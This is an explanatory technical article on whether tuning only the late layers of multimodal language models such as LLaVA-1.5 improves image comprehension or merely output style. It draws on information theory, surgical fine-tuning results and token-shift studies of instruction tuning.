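# Whether tuning only the late layers of a language model improves its understanding of images or only its style of answering

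## The claim and the parts of a multimodal model it concerns

A multimodal language model accepts images or sound as well as text. Developers usually build one by attaching an image encoder to a language model that already works on text, then training the combination on pictures with questions and answers about them. Many users then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, such as medical scans or satellite photographs. A language model is largely a stack of similar processing steps, called blocks or layers. Some users fine-tune only the last few blocks, those nearest the output, and leave the rest frozen, or unchanged.

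Tuning only the late layers often raises a model's scores. Some researchers argue that the model has only learned what the wanted answers look like and gets no more information from the image than before. A hospital that tunes a model on scans needs to know whether they are right, because a model that finds more in a scan can sound much like one that only words its findings like a radiologist. Most of the evidence comes from small open models that take images, and it may not apply to the largest commercial systems or to audio.

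### From picture to answer

Much of this research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. Suppose somebody gives it a photograph of a kitchen table with a blue bowl and three apples, one of them half hidden behind the bowl, and asks how many apples are on the table.

The photograph goes first to the image encoder, a separate network of about 0.3 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In LLaVA-1.5, as *Imp* (2024) describes it, the encoder turns the picture into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 vectors, one for each small patch. The language model cannot use these directly, so a small network called the connector converts each one into a vector of the same length as those that stand for words. The connector was a single matrix in the first LLaVA, the subject of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), and is a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. The question is split into tokens, which are words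 or pieces of words, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The image vectors and the question vectors then form one sequence, and the language model applies the same operations to both.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give a compact notation for what follows. Let the sequence have $N$ positions and the model $L$ blocks (32 in the smaller LLaVA-1.5). The vector at position $i$ after block $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$, and $h_i^{0}$ is the vector that went in. Each block adds two terms to it:

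$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention. For each position, attention compares the hidden state there with itself and with those at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and returns a weighted mix of information from those positions. The term $f_i^{\ell}$ comes from the feed-forward part of the block, which works on each position separately. Information about the apples can therefore pass from an image position to a word position only through attention. Since the image precedes the question and attention uses only the current and earlier positions, the hidden states at the image positions do not depend on the question, so any selection of what matters for counting apples has to happen at the text positions.

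The hidden state is thus a running sum. A late block receives the total that the earlier blocks have built up and adds its own contribution, so while the earlier blocks stay frozen it has only their total to work with. After the last block, the output layer, a matrix $E$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary, turns the hidden state at the last position into a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

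$$P = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_N^{L})$$

In the simplest setting, the model takes the most probable token as the first word of the answer, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete.

The idea that late blocks handle style is plausible because earlier and later blocks seem to do different work. Zhang and colleagues traced image information in LLaVA models as it moved into the question tokens in the early and middle blocks, and from there to the last position in the later ones. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, likewise describe the late blocks as specialising in answer generation.

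### How the parts get their training

Training usually has two stages. The first trains only the connector, while the image encoder and the language model stay frozen. In the original LLaVA, the task at this stage was to caption images, according to the tutorial notes *Large Multimodal Models* (2023). The second stage, visual instruction tuning, trains the connector and the language model together on images, each paired with an instruction and the desired response. LLaVA-1.5 used 665,000 such examples, partly from academic question sets and partly from text that a GPT model wrote. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that the first stage took about six hours and the second about twenty on eight A100 processors.

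According to the tutorial notes, training only the connector on the instruction data was enough for a chat demonstration, though it took longer. A model can apparently hold a passable conversation about pictures without any change to the blocks of its language model. This makes later experiments harder to interpret, because many studies of "late" tuning also train the connector, which comes before every block.

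In the second stage, or in a later round on a user's own task, training can adjust the weights in full or go through LoRA (low-rank adaptation); *SVIT* (2023) used both on LLaVA. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W^{*}$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W^{*} + BA$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W^{*}$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. LoRA limits how a matrix can change, but it can be attached to any block in the stack, so a result about "LoRA tuning" is about late blocks only if the LoRA matrices were in the late blocks.

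### Why anyone trains only the late blocks

One reason to tune only the late blocks is to save memory and computation. Training has to store a gradient and, with the usual optimisers, two running averages for every weight it adjusts, but none of these for frozen weights. If everything before the late blocks is frozen, the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, can also stop after them. That second saving is lost if the connector trains too, because the error signal must travel back through the whole stack to reach it. Palacios and colleagues trained eleven middle blocks of LLaVA-1.5 together with the connector, and the run still took 86% as long as full tuning.

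Forgetting is probably the better reason. A model that learns a new task can lose abilities it had before. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) compared a frozen language model with one that was trained along with the new image components. The trained version reached a lower loss, even on validation data, but on VisDial, a test built on dialogues about images, it ranked the right item first in 1.0% of cases, compared with 14.6% for the frozen version. Text abilities are also at risk. *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (2025) examines six of them, from factual knowledge to safety, in models whose developers had tuned the language part on images or video.

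Late tuning seems to limit such damage. In *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained VILA, a model with three billion weights, on IconQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about abstract diagrams. Tuning every block cut the model's score on general image questions from 61.41 to 37.31. Tuning only the last two blocks left that score at 60.16 and raised the IconQA score from 55.56 to 84.69.

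Habit is another reason for tuning only the late layers. Before chatbots, people adapting text classifiers often kept the lower blocks unchanged, because they thought these held general knowledge of the language, and retrained the upper blocks with a new output layer. That was a sensible default for text. But images are unfamiliar input to the language model, and the lower blocks process them first.

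### Three strengths of the claim

Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) make the claim in *REMEDY*, a paper about merging separately tuned models. They applied LoRA to either the first two or the last two blocks of LLaVA-1.5 and trained the connector in both cases. Their example is a map with Rhode Island highlighted, four colonies to choose from, and an instruction to explain the choice. The model with tuned early blocks picked Rhode Island and gave reasons. The model with tuned late blocks gave a wrong letter and no explanation. They write that this second model seems to "merely mimic the output text style" and has not really understood either the picture or the question. One example is weak evidence for this, and a model that used the map but misread it would also give a wrong letter. The paper also reports higher benchmark scores for early tuning, but a lower score does not show what the late-tuned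 model learned.

Huang and colleagues turned the observation into a general principle, writing that tuning the last blocks "primarily refines output text style". (Their "Top" layers are the ones nearest the input, the reverse of common usage.) They base this on how well VILA captioned everyday photographs after training on questions about pathology slides. Its score fell from 106.60 to 99.92 when only the last two blocks were tuned, and rose to 108.35 when only the first two were. The caption metric, CIDEr, measures overlap with the wording of human captions. The drop may well mean that the short answers in the pathology set had overwritten the model's way of writing captions, which would fit the principle. It is not evidence about whether the model had learned to recognize more in a pathology slide. The two papers are also not independent, since Didi Zhu is an author of both and Huang and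 colleagues cite *REMEDY* for the point. Both also cite work by Ghosh and colleagues on instruction tuning in text-only models.

The claim comes in three strengths, and much confusion arises from sliding between them.

- **Style only.** Late tuning changes how the model answers and nothing in what it draws from the picture. A single solid gain in comprehension, with only the late blocks in training, would refute this.
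- **Mainly style.** Most of the gain is style, and some of it is real. Testing this means splitting a gain into two parts, and the split could differ from task to task.
- **Less efficient.** Late tuning can improve comprehension, but the same effort elsewhere in the stack would improve it more. Testing this means training at several depths with the same data and the same number of blocks.

*REMEDY* uses the word "merely", which makes its claim the style-only form. Huang and colleagues use "primarily", which makes theirs the mainly-style form, although their sentence goes on to deny true comprehension altogether. The less-efficient form is an inference from comparisons between layers. For instance, Palacios and colleagues found that tuning only the middle blocks of LLaVA-1.5 recovered 98.9% of the performance of full tuning, while tuning all the early and late blocks recovered 93.7%. A result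 like this favours tuning the middle blocks but doesn't support the style-only form, though readers can easily think it does.

### Style, comprehension and the benchmark score

None of the three forms can be tested until "style" and "comprehension" are defined in measurable terms. Output style here means the wording, length, format and tone of an answer, and the choice of answer form, such as a letter, a number or a sentence. To measure a change in style, one can list the statements each answer makes about the picture and compare the lists from before and after tuning. If the lists agree but the texts differ, only the style has changed. Comprehension means using what the input shows to answer correctly, even when the wording of the question, the answer format or the picture changes.

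Before tuning, the model says that the photograph of the kitchen table seems to show a couple of apples next to a blue bowl. After tuning, it might reply "2", which repeats the wrong count in a new format. It might instead reply "Three, one of them behind the bowl", which is new and correct. A model that understood the image would change that answer to two if somebody removed the hidden apple from the photograph. Or the tuned model might reply that five ripe apples lie in a rustic basket, a fluent answer that would be much the same if the photograph were blank.

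*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, that other researchers had tuned on biomedical, food or satellite images. When asked to describe an image without being given one, the untuned model typically refused, while the tuned models often described something from their own field. This shows that a model can produce a fluent image description without an image, although the experiment was not on late blocks.

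Caption length makes it harder to separate understanding from style. A tuned model that writes longer captions may mention a third apple that the original model left out, and so make more statements about the image. But the original model might have answered "three" if asked how many apples there were. In that case tuning has not changed the model's understanding, so a comparison of captions should also include the models' answers to direct questions.

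For dependence on the picture, Palacios and colleagues offer a simple measure, image reliance:

$$\text{image reliance} = \frac{\text{score with image} - \text{score without image}}{\text{score with image}}$$

They average image reliance over several models to rank benchmarks, but it also works for a single model. Suppose a model scores 60 with the images and 45 without them, giving an image reliance of 0.25. If tuning raises the two scores to 72 and 57, image reliance falls to 0.21, and the whole 12-point gain could be achieved without the images. Image reliance measures how much the images contribute to the overall score, but it doesn't show which details the model got right.

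*VisMin* (2024) tests comprehension with pairs of nearly identical images that differ in one respect, such as an object, a count or a spatial relation, and a matching caption for each. The Text score requires choosing the right caption for each image, the Image score requires choosing the right image for each caption, and the Group score requires both. After fine-tuning on data of this kind, Idefics2, an open model with eight billion weights, gained 64.4%, 57.2% and 64.5% on the three scores for spatial relations. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the test format, but familiarity is a less likely explanation for the tuned model's overall improvement of more than 5% on other benchmarks of fine detail. The training covered the connector and used LoRA-type matrices in the language model, so the results are evidence that tuning with little compute can improve comprehension, but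 they don't show what tuning the late blocks alone could do.

An ordinary benchmark score cannot distinguish these cases. Many benchmarks count an answer as correct only if it matches a reference, and their prompts specify a fixed form, typically with an instruction like "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly". If the kitchen table had held just two apples, the vague reply about a couple of apples could have scored zero and the reply "2" full marks, although both mean the same thing. A model can also raise its score by learning that "2" is the most common answer in the set, without using the image.

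*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* lists scores for each step in the development of LLaVA-1.5, which give a rough idea of how much training on answer format can affect results. On MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the original model scored 809.6, and the version trained with prompts about answer format scored 1,323.8. The developers made another change between those two measurements, so the prompts account for only part of the rise. On MM-Vet, which the paper uses to represent natural conversation about images, the same two versions scored 25.5 and 26.3.

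## What a change to the late blocks can and cannot alter

Benchmark scores cannot separate comprehension from style, but freezing the early blocks does put a hard limit on what late tuning can achieve. This limit is much weaker than the claim that late tuning can change only style. The argument for that claim is that whatever the model takes from a picture stays the same when the early blocks are frozen, so only the phrasing can change.

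### The limit that frozen blocks impose

Suppose a user tunes the last two of the 32 blocks in LLaVA-1.5, along with the output layer, and freezes the image encoder, the connector and the first 30 blocks. Let $x$ be a photograph with a question, and let $h$ be the function that the frozen parts compute. Its value is the full set of hidden states at the cut, one for each of the $N$ positions:

$$h(x) = (h_1^{30}, h_2^{30}, \dots, h_N^{30})$$

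Everything after the cut forms a second function, $g$, so the model's probabilities for the next word are $g(h(x))$. Training replaces $g$ with $g'$ and leaves $h$ unchanged. For the same photograph and question, every hidden state up to block 30 is therefore identical before and after training.

A model is asked the same question about two photographs of a kitchen table, one with an apple behind the bowl and one without. If the earlier blocks produce the same output for both, so that $h(x_1) = h(x_2)$, then $g'(h(x_1)) = g'(h(x_2))$ for every possible version $g'$ of the last two blocks. No amount of data and no training method can then make the last two blocks respond differently to the two pictures.

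The data-processing inequality is a graded version of the same limit: processing a signal cannot add information about anything outside it. Mutual information, written $I(Y;X)$, measures in bits how much $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X$ the photograph and question, $S = h(X)$ the states at the cut, and $\hat{Y}$ the first word of the model's reply. The states depend on the right answer only through the input, and the reply depends on it only through the states, so

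$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;S) \le I(Y;X)$$

Late tuning can raise only the term on the left. If a set of photographs shows zero, one, two or three apples equally often, the input holds 2 bits of information about the count. If the frozen blocks produce the same states for two apples as for three, 1.5 bits remain, and no tuning of the late blocks can get more than 75% of the counts right. The tuned weights do hold knowledge from the training examples, such as that kitchen photographs usually show two apples, but that only improves the guess. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains that processing can reduce noise or make a calculation feasible but cannot replace missing data.

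### Why the limit rarely decides the matter

Exact collisions of this kind almost never happen in text models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, two different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last position. The proof assumes smooth components, random starting weights and ordinary gradient descent. Under these assumptions, two prompts can collide only for a set of weight values that has probability zero, and training does not move a model into that set. They also compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in six models and found no two identical. Their algorithm recovered every word of the original prompts from the hidden states of a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

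The proof does not cover images. *QuoVLA* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, extends it to them by assuming that the conversion from image to input vectors never merges two images. In practice, real losses occur in that conversion. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every photograph to 336 pixels on each side before encoding it, so a detail that covers a few pixels of a large scan may be gone before the first block runs. The connector may lose more. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) found that connectors changed 40 to 60% of the nearest-neighbour rankings among images, and that poor reconstruction of individual patches from the connector's output was associated with worse captions. Tuning blocks, whether late or early, cannot recover information truly lost at these stages.

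What survives as far as the language model probably survives to the cut as well, at least in principle. Whether two late blocks can make use of it is another matter. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who can't. They replace mutual information with a quantity that depends on a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors:

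$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid S)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid S)$ is the lowest average prediction loss any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when given $S$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without $S$. Computation can increase this usable information, as decryption does. For late tuning, $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of functions the trained blocks can learn. A frozen stack can leave the count of apples in a form that is easy or hard for these blocks to use.

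### An example with two features

Let $a = 1$ if an apple lies to the left of the bowl and $b = 1$ if one lies to the right, with each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose the frozen blocks pass on only these two numbers, and the model is asked whether an apple is on exactly one side.

A linear output layer computes a score $w_a a + w_b b + k$ and answers "yes" when the score is positive. For the two "yes" cases it needs $w_a + k > 0$ and $w_b + k > 0$, which add up to $w_a + w_b + 2k > 0$. For the two "no" cases it needs $k \le 0$ and $w_a + w_b + k \le 0$, which add up to $w_a + w_b + 2k \le 0$. These two sums contradict each other, so no choice of weights works.

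A late feed-forward block needs only two internal units, $u = \max(0, a+b)$ and $v = \max(0, a+b-1)$. The combination $u - 2v$ then gives the right answer in every case:

| $a$ | $b$ | $u$ | $v$ | $u-2v$ | Apple on exactly one side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

The mutual information between the two features and the answer is 1 bit both before and after the feed-forward block. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only logistic predictors, which turn a linear score into a probability, the usable information before the block is 0 bits, because the best predictor gives "yes" a probability of one half in all four cases. After the block, the usable information is 1 bit.

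A third feature, $d$, is 1 if an apple lies behind the bowl. If the frozen blocks discard $d$, the output layer, the feed-forward block and a stack of twenty trained blocks can only guess whether an apple is there. If $d$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other features, each is right 50% of the time.

The tuned feed-forward block in this example lets the model report something about the picture that it could not report before, and the model's answer changes correctly when somebody removes an apple. By the definitions above, late tuning alone has improved comprehension. The architecture therefore does not limit late tuning to changes in style, though the style-only claim might still be true of the models people actually tune. The example also shows why results from tuning only the output layer do not carry over to tuning whole late blocks.

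### How late tuning could still improve comprehension

Attention in the late blocks can read directly from the image positions, whose hidden states do not depend on the question. If the frozen blocks copied the wrong detail to the question tokens, a retrained late block could read a different one from the image positions.

Late blocks may not read much from the image at present. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) traced the image's contribution in LLaVA models by copying hidden states from one run into another. Up to layer 11, the contribution was present only at the image positions, and by layer 28 the position that produces the answer carried all of it. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked attention to the image in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 blocks. When the model gave direct answers to counting questions about synthetic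 scenes, preventing the question tokens from reading the image from about block 44 upwards did not measurably worsen its answers. On real photographs, the threshold was about block 24. The last blocks in these models therefore hardly need to read the image for a short answer. But these experiments measured what the trained models relied on, and tuning might teach a late block to read the image even if it did not do so before.

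Late attention already matters in another model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested it on pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. The model counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones, mostly because it repeated the familiar number. The researchers then copied the hidden state at the last position from the run on the edited picture into the run on the ordinary one. Inserting it before the attention step of layer 27, out of 36, moved the score difference between the two counts by 0.067 towards the edited count, while inserting it just after that step moved the difference by 0.227. The feed-forward part of the same layer added nothing. So attention about three quarters of the way through the model brought in information about the edit that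 the last position had not been using.

The same experiments suggest that late blocks often have unused information to work with. In 49.8% of the cases where the 3B model gave the familiar number, and 62.5% for the 7B model, a probe (a small neural network trained to classify the hidden states) put more than half its probability on the right number at some middle layer. The probe may have done some of the computation itself, but a late block could do that too. *CueClash* (2026) found a similar gap for depth. A linear probe could recover depth with an $R^2$ of 0.86 from the vectors entering the language model, but much of that information was missing from the maps the model drew.

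Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3B model on such pairs, which raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then replaced groups of layers in the original model with the tuned versions. Replacing only the middle layers raised accuracy to 24.3%, and most of the improvement came when the replacement included the final 14 to 20 layers. I would not call this a test of late tuning, since the other layers had changed during the same training, and a model might improve on these pictures just by learning to rely less on the familiar number. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers affect only wording.

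Palacios and colleagues found evidence on the other side when they trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5 for multiple-choice questions. By about layer 14, the classifiers were roughly as accurate as the full model, and the later layers mainly converted an answer that was already present into the corresponding letter. The late blocks therefore seem to add little on such questions. However, they developed this role when all the layers were trained together, and they may be able to learn others.

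Longer answers weaken the frozen-block argument further, because the model feeds each generated word back in at the first block. The states for the photograph and the question stay the same, since each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. But the new word gets fresh states from all 30 frozen blocks, and at each block it can attend to the image again. It can thus use image states from below the cut, including details that later frozen blocks had lost. The limit derived above strictly holds only for the first word. For a whole answer, two photographs are sure to be indistinguishable only if their states match at every frozen block.

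If late tuning teaches the model to list the apples before it gives a number, the model's style has changed, but its count may also become correct, because the frozen blocks now process "one on the left, one on the right, one behind the bowl" before the model has to count. Osaka and colleagues offer some support for this. While Qwen2.5-VL-32B reasoned in steps about synthetic scenes, they replaced its stored image states with those of a picture that had a different count. The swap pulled the model's answers towards the other picture's count if it happened before the model had written down the colours it needed, but had no observable effect afterwards. Reasoning in steps did not make the model more accurate on real photographs, though, so a tuned habit of listing things first will not always help.

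The argument has one last gap, which is that the connector may be trained along with the late blocks. The blocks of $h$ are then still frozen, but they receive different vectors, so their hidden states change at every depth. The limit then applies only to the image encoder's output. *REMEDY* trained the connector in this way, so the frozen-block argument cannot support its conclusion about style. In some newer models, image features enter the language model at more than one point, and each point needs checking. *CueClash* reports that Qwen3-VL also adds image features to the first three blocks of its language model.

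### Surgical fine-tuning

The closest theoretical precedent comes from image classifiers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked which part of a trained network to tune when the new data differ from the old. They concluded that tuning the first layer suits changed inputs and tuning the last layer suits changed labels.

They prove this for a network with two layers,

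$$f(x) = v^{\top}\phi(Bx)$$

where $B$ is the first layer, $v$ is the last, and $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero. The network starts with no error on the old data. Suppose the inputs change from $x$ to $Ax$, for some invertible matrix $A$, and the right answers stay the same. A new first layer $BA^{-1}$ undoes the change exactly. Tuning only the last layer can fail. If $A$ flips the sign of every input and all entries of $Bx$ used to be positive, they are now all negative, and $\phi$ turns them into zeros. Every input then produces the same state, and no choice of $v$ can tell them apart.

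If the inputs stay the same and the right answers are multiplied by a number $t$, replacing the last layer $v$ with $tv$ solves the problem. Tuning only the first layer $B$ can fail in this case. For example, if $t = -1$ and $v$ has only positive entries, the network would need to output negative numbers, which it cannot do with any choice of $B$.

Both failures are constructed cases, so they show only that tuning the wrong layer can fail, not that it usually does. The first is also less of a concern for a language model, because each block adds to the running total instead of replacing it, which makes the old contents hard to erase. A further theorem shows that tuning only the first layer can beat tuning every layer. It assumes a linear network with a single internal unit, and enough examples to cover the new kinds of input but too few to cover the old ones. Under these conditions, full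 tuning forgets part of what the network had learned. This supports freezing part of the network, but the theorem does not compare early with late tuning.

One experiment on real images changed almost nothing but the answer format. Lee and colleagues renumbered the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on. Accuracy fell to 0%, and tuning the best single part of the network raised it to 93.8%. For changes of this kind, the best part to tune was the last layer. Relabelling alone can therefore produce a large gain, since the network had learned nothing new about the photographs.

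They also added noise to the weights of one part of a trained classifier at a time. With noise in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining the last layer reached only 33.7%. With noise in the last layer, retraining that layer gave 91.8%, while retraining the first block gave 37.4%.

Natural changes gave messier results. Camelyon17 contains medical images from several hospitals with different equipment and processing, a difference that Lee and colleagues regard as close to a change in the input. FMoW contains satellite images, and the models were tested on images of Africa after training on other data. Lee and colleagues describe this as closer to a change in intermediate features, such as the shape and spacing of buildings. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the image model CLIP ViT-B/16 under two training algorithms, SGD and AdamW.

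| Part tuned | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 |
| Everything | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 |
| Embedding layer (the first) | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 |

With SGD, tuning the embedding layer beat tuning the last three blocks by 8.1 points on Camelyon17, but the last three blocks won by 8.9 points on FMoW. With AdamW, the Camelyon17 gap shrinks to 0.3 points, partly because the model was already at 96.2% before any tuning, and the FMoW gap shrinks to 4.3. The tuning sets had only 100 images for Camelyon17 and 62 for FMoW, and the SGD result for the last three blocks on Camelyon17 had a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three runs. The FMoW result still counts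 against the view that late layers only handle output, because tuning the last three blocks helped far more than tuning the last layer, even though a classifier has no prose style to adjust and the set of labels was the same.

### Whether images count as a changed input

Images seem to be a clear case of changed input for a language model that has only processed text, because the model receives a new kind of vector but still outputs words as before. The theory of Lee and colleagues, applied directly, would favour tuning the early blocks.

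The comparison is loose, however. Their proof requires every new input to be an old one passed through an invertible matrix, and a photograph is not a transformed sentence. The connector also comes before the language model and may already do what the retrained first layer does. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) trained only the connector for nine combinations of frozen image encoders and language models. The resulting models' captions scored 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B, a fully trained model. *LatentLens* then compared the vectors at the image positions with the hidden states that the language model produces for words in ordinary sentences. Even at the input, the image vectors most resembled text states from the middle layers, around 8 to 16.

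If image vectors arrive in a form that normally appears halfway up the model's blocks, the early blocks may contribute little to processing them. When Palacios and colleagues let image vectors skip the first six blocks, average performance stayed above 90% of normal in the three models they plotted. Performance collapsed when text skipped just a few early blocks. This makes the middle blocks a more natural place to tune than the earliest ones, although a block that does little for images now might do more after training.

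Most users start from a model that can already read images, and what needs to change depends on their task. For a hospital, a new scanner changes the input, a new report template changes the output, and recognising a disease the model has never been trained on probably requires new intermediate features. Many datasets combine these kinds of change. IconQA, which Huang and colleagues used to tune VILA, has both abstract diagrams and a multiple-choice format, so the theory does not clearly predict which blocks should benefit most.

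## What instruction tuning changes in a text model

The idea that fine-tuning changes how a model answers more than what it knows comes from research on text-only chatbots. Most of those studies compare a whole model before and after training, but one important exception trained only the output layer.

A text chatbot starts as a base model, which learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text during pretraining. A base model makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question by repeating it or inventing more questions. Developers therefore train it further with instruction tuning, which uses instructions paired with good responses, and often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of response people prefer. Researchers in this field call both steps "alignment."

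### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment only teaches the model which of the many formats in its pretraining text to use with a user. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

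To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion weights, on just 1,000 examples. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer sites and forums. The prompts varied widely, but the responses shared one helpful tone. Crowd workers compared the tuned model with other chatbots on 300 new prompts. They judged its response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and tended to prefer it to a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

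This experiment shows that people can like the responses of a model that has had very little instruction tuning, but it is weaker evidence about what the tuning changed. Tone and layout can sway people choosing between two responses, so a preference test partly measures style. The experiment also provides no evidence about the role of different layers, because the training was not restricted to any part of the model.

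### Comparing two models word by word

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing a tuned model with its own base model at every token of an answer. Their method, token-shift analysis, has three steps:

1. Give the tuned model a question and let it write its answer, always taking the most probable token.
2. For each token in that answer, give the base model the question and the part of the answer that comes before the token.
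3. Compare the base model's probabilities for the next token with those of the tuned model.

The simplest measure is the rank the base model gives to the token that the tuned model chose. At rank 1 the position is "unshifted", at rank 2 or 3 it is "marginal", and beyond that it is "shifted". A second measure is the probability the base model gives to the same token. The third, KL divergence, compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary:

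$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{v} P_{\text{tuned}}(v)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

It is zero when the two models agree completely, and it grows when the tuned model favours tokens that the base model finds unlikely.

The method also works for images. Suppose the tuned model's answer about the kitchen table begins "There are three". After "There are", the tuned model gives "three" a probability of 0.8 and "two" 0.2, while the untuned model gives "three" 0.4 and "two" 0.6. The untuned model ranks the chosen token, "three", second, so the position is marginal. The KL divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.6) \approx 0.33$.

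Lin and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 instructions, with Llama-2-7B as the base model and its chat version as the tuned one. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and at 92.2% the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which open a sentence, set a tone or introduce a refusal. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model would have chosen most of the same informative words, including "Chihuahua". The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

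These percentages overstate how similar the two models are when each generates text alone, because at every step the base model is given the tuned model's words so far. It may be able to continue a good answer that it would never have started. Lin and colleagues similarly interpret the result as showing that the base model already has the knowledge and that a suitable opening prompts the model to use it.

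The percentages also give every token the same weight, which is a larger problem for judging comprehension. If the tuned model answers "There are three apples on the table, one of them behind the bowl", and the untuned model would have written "two" instead of "three" but agreed on everything else, the models differ on only one word in thirteen, but that word determines whether the answer is correct. With the probabilities above, that position would not even count as shifted. Comprehension can therefore improve even when the share of shifted tokens is low.

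Their second experiment changed no weights. They put a general description of a good assistant and three example exchanges in front of each new question, 1,011 tokens in total, and called the method URIAL. GPT models then rated the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for the official tuned version. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of its chat version.

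This is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the token counts, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model must already have had the ability. But the evidence covers only the qualities the test measured, and Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for tasks such as coding and mathematics. The success of a prompt also doesn't suggest that the late blocks determine style, since every block can attend to the examples in the prompt.

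### LoRA, full tuning and the amount of data

*REMEDY* and Huang and colleagues both cite the text study *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* by Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024). The researchers tuned base versions of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion weights), Mistral-7B and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), either in full or with LoRA at rank 8. They used five instruction sets: LIMA (1,000 examples), Dolly (15,000), Alpaca (52,000), the medical set MedInstruct (52,000) and Tulu-V2-Mix (326,000). They then ran token-shift analysis on the results.

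LoRA changed the models' word choices very little, however much data was used, while full tuning changed them much more. The researchers split each sentence of a response into its first 5% of tokens and the remaining 95%. After LoRA tuning, the KL divergence from the base model was high in the first part and dropped sharply in the second. After full tuning, it was spread more evenly across the two. They conclude that LoRA mainly teaches a model how to begin a sentence, and that the rest comes from pretraining.

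If so, more data should not make a LoRA-tuned model more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo rated the factual accuracy of responses from 1 to 5, and Llama-2-7B received these averages after training on different amounts of Tulu-V2-Mix:

| Training examples | LoRA | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 2.13 |
| 25,000 | 3.62 | 2.47 |
| 150,000 | 3.66 | 2.59 |
| 326,000 | 3.72 | 3.35 |

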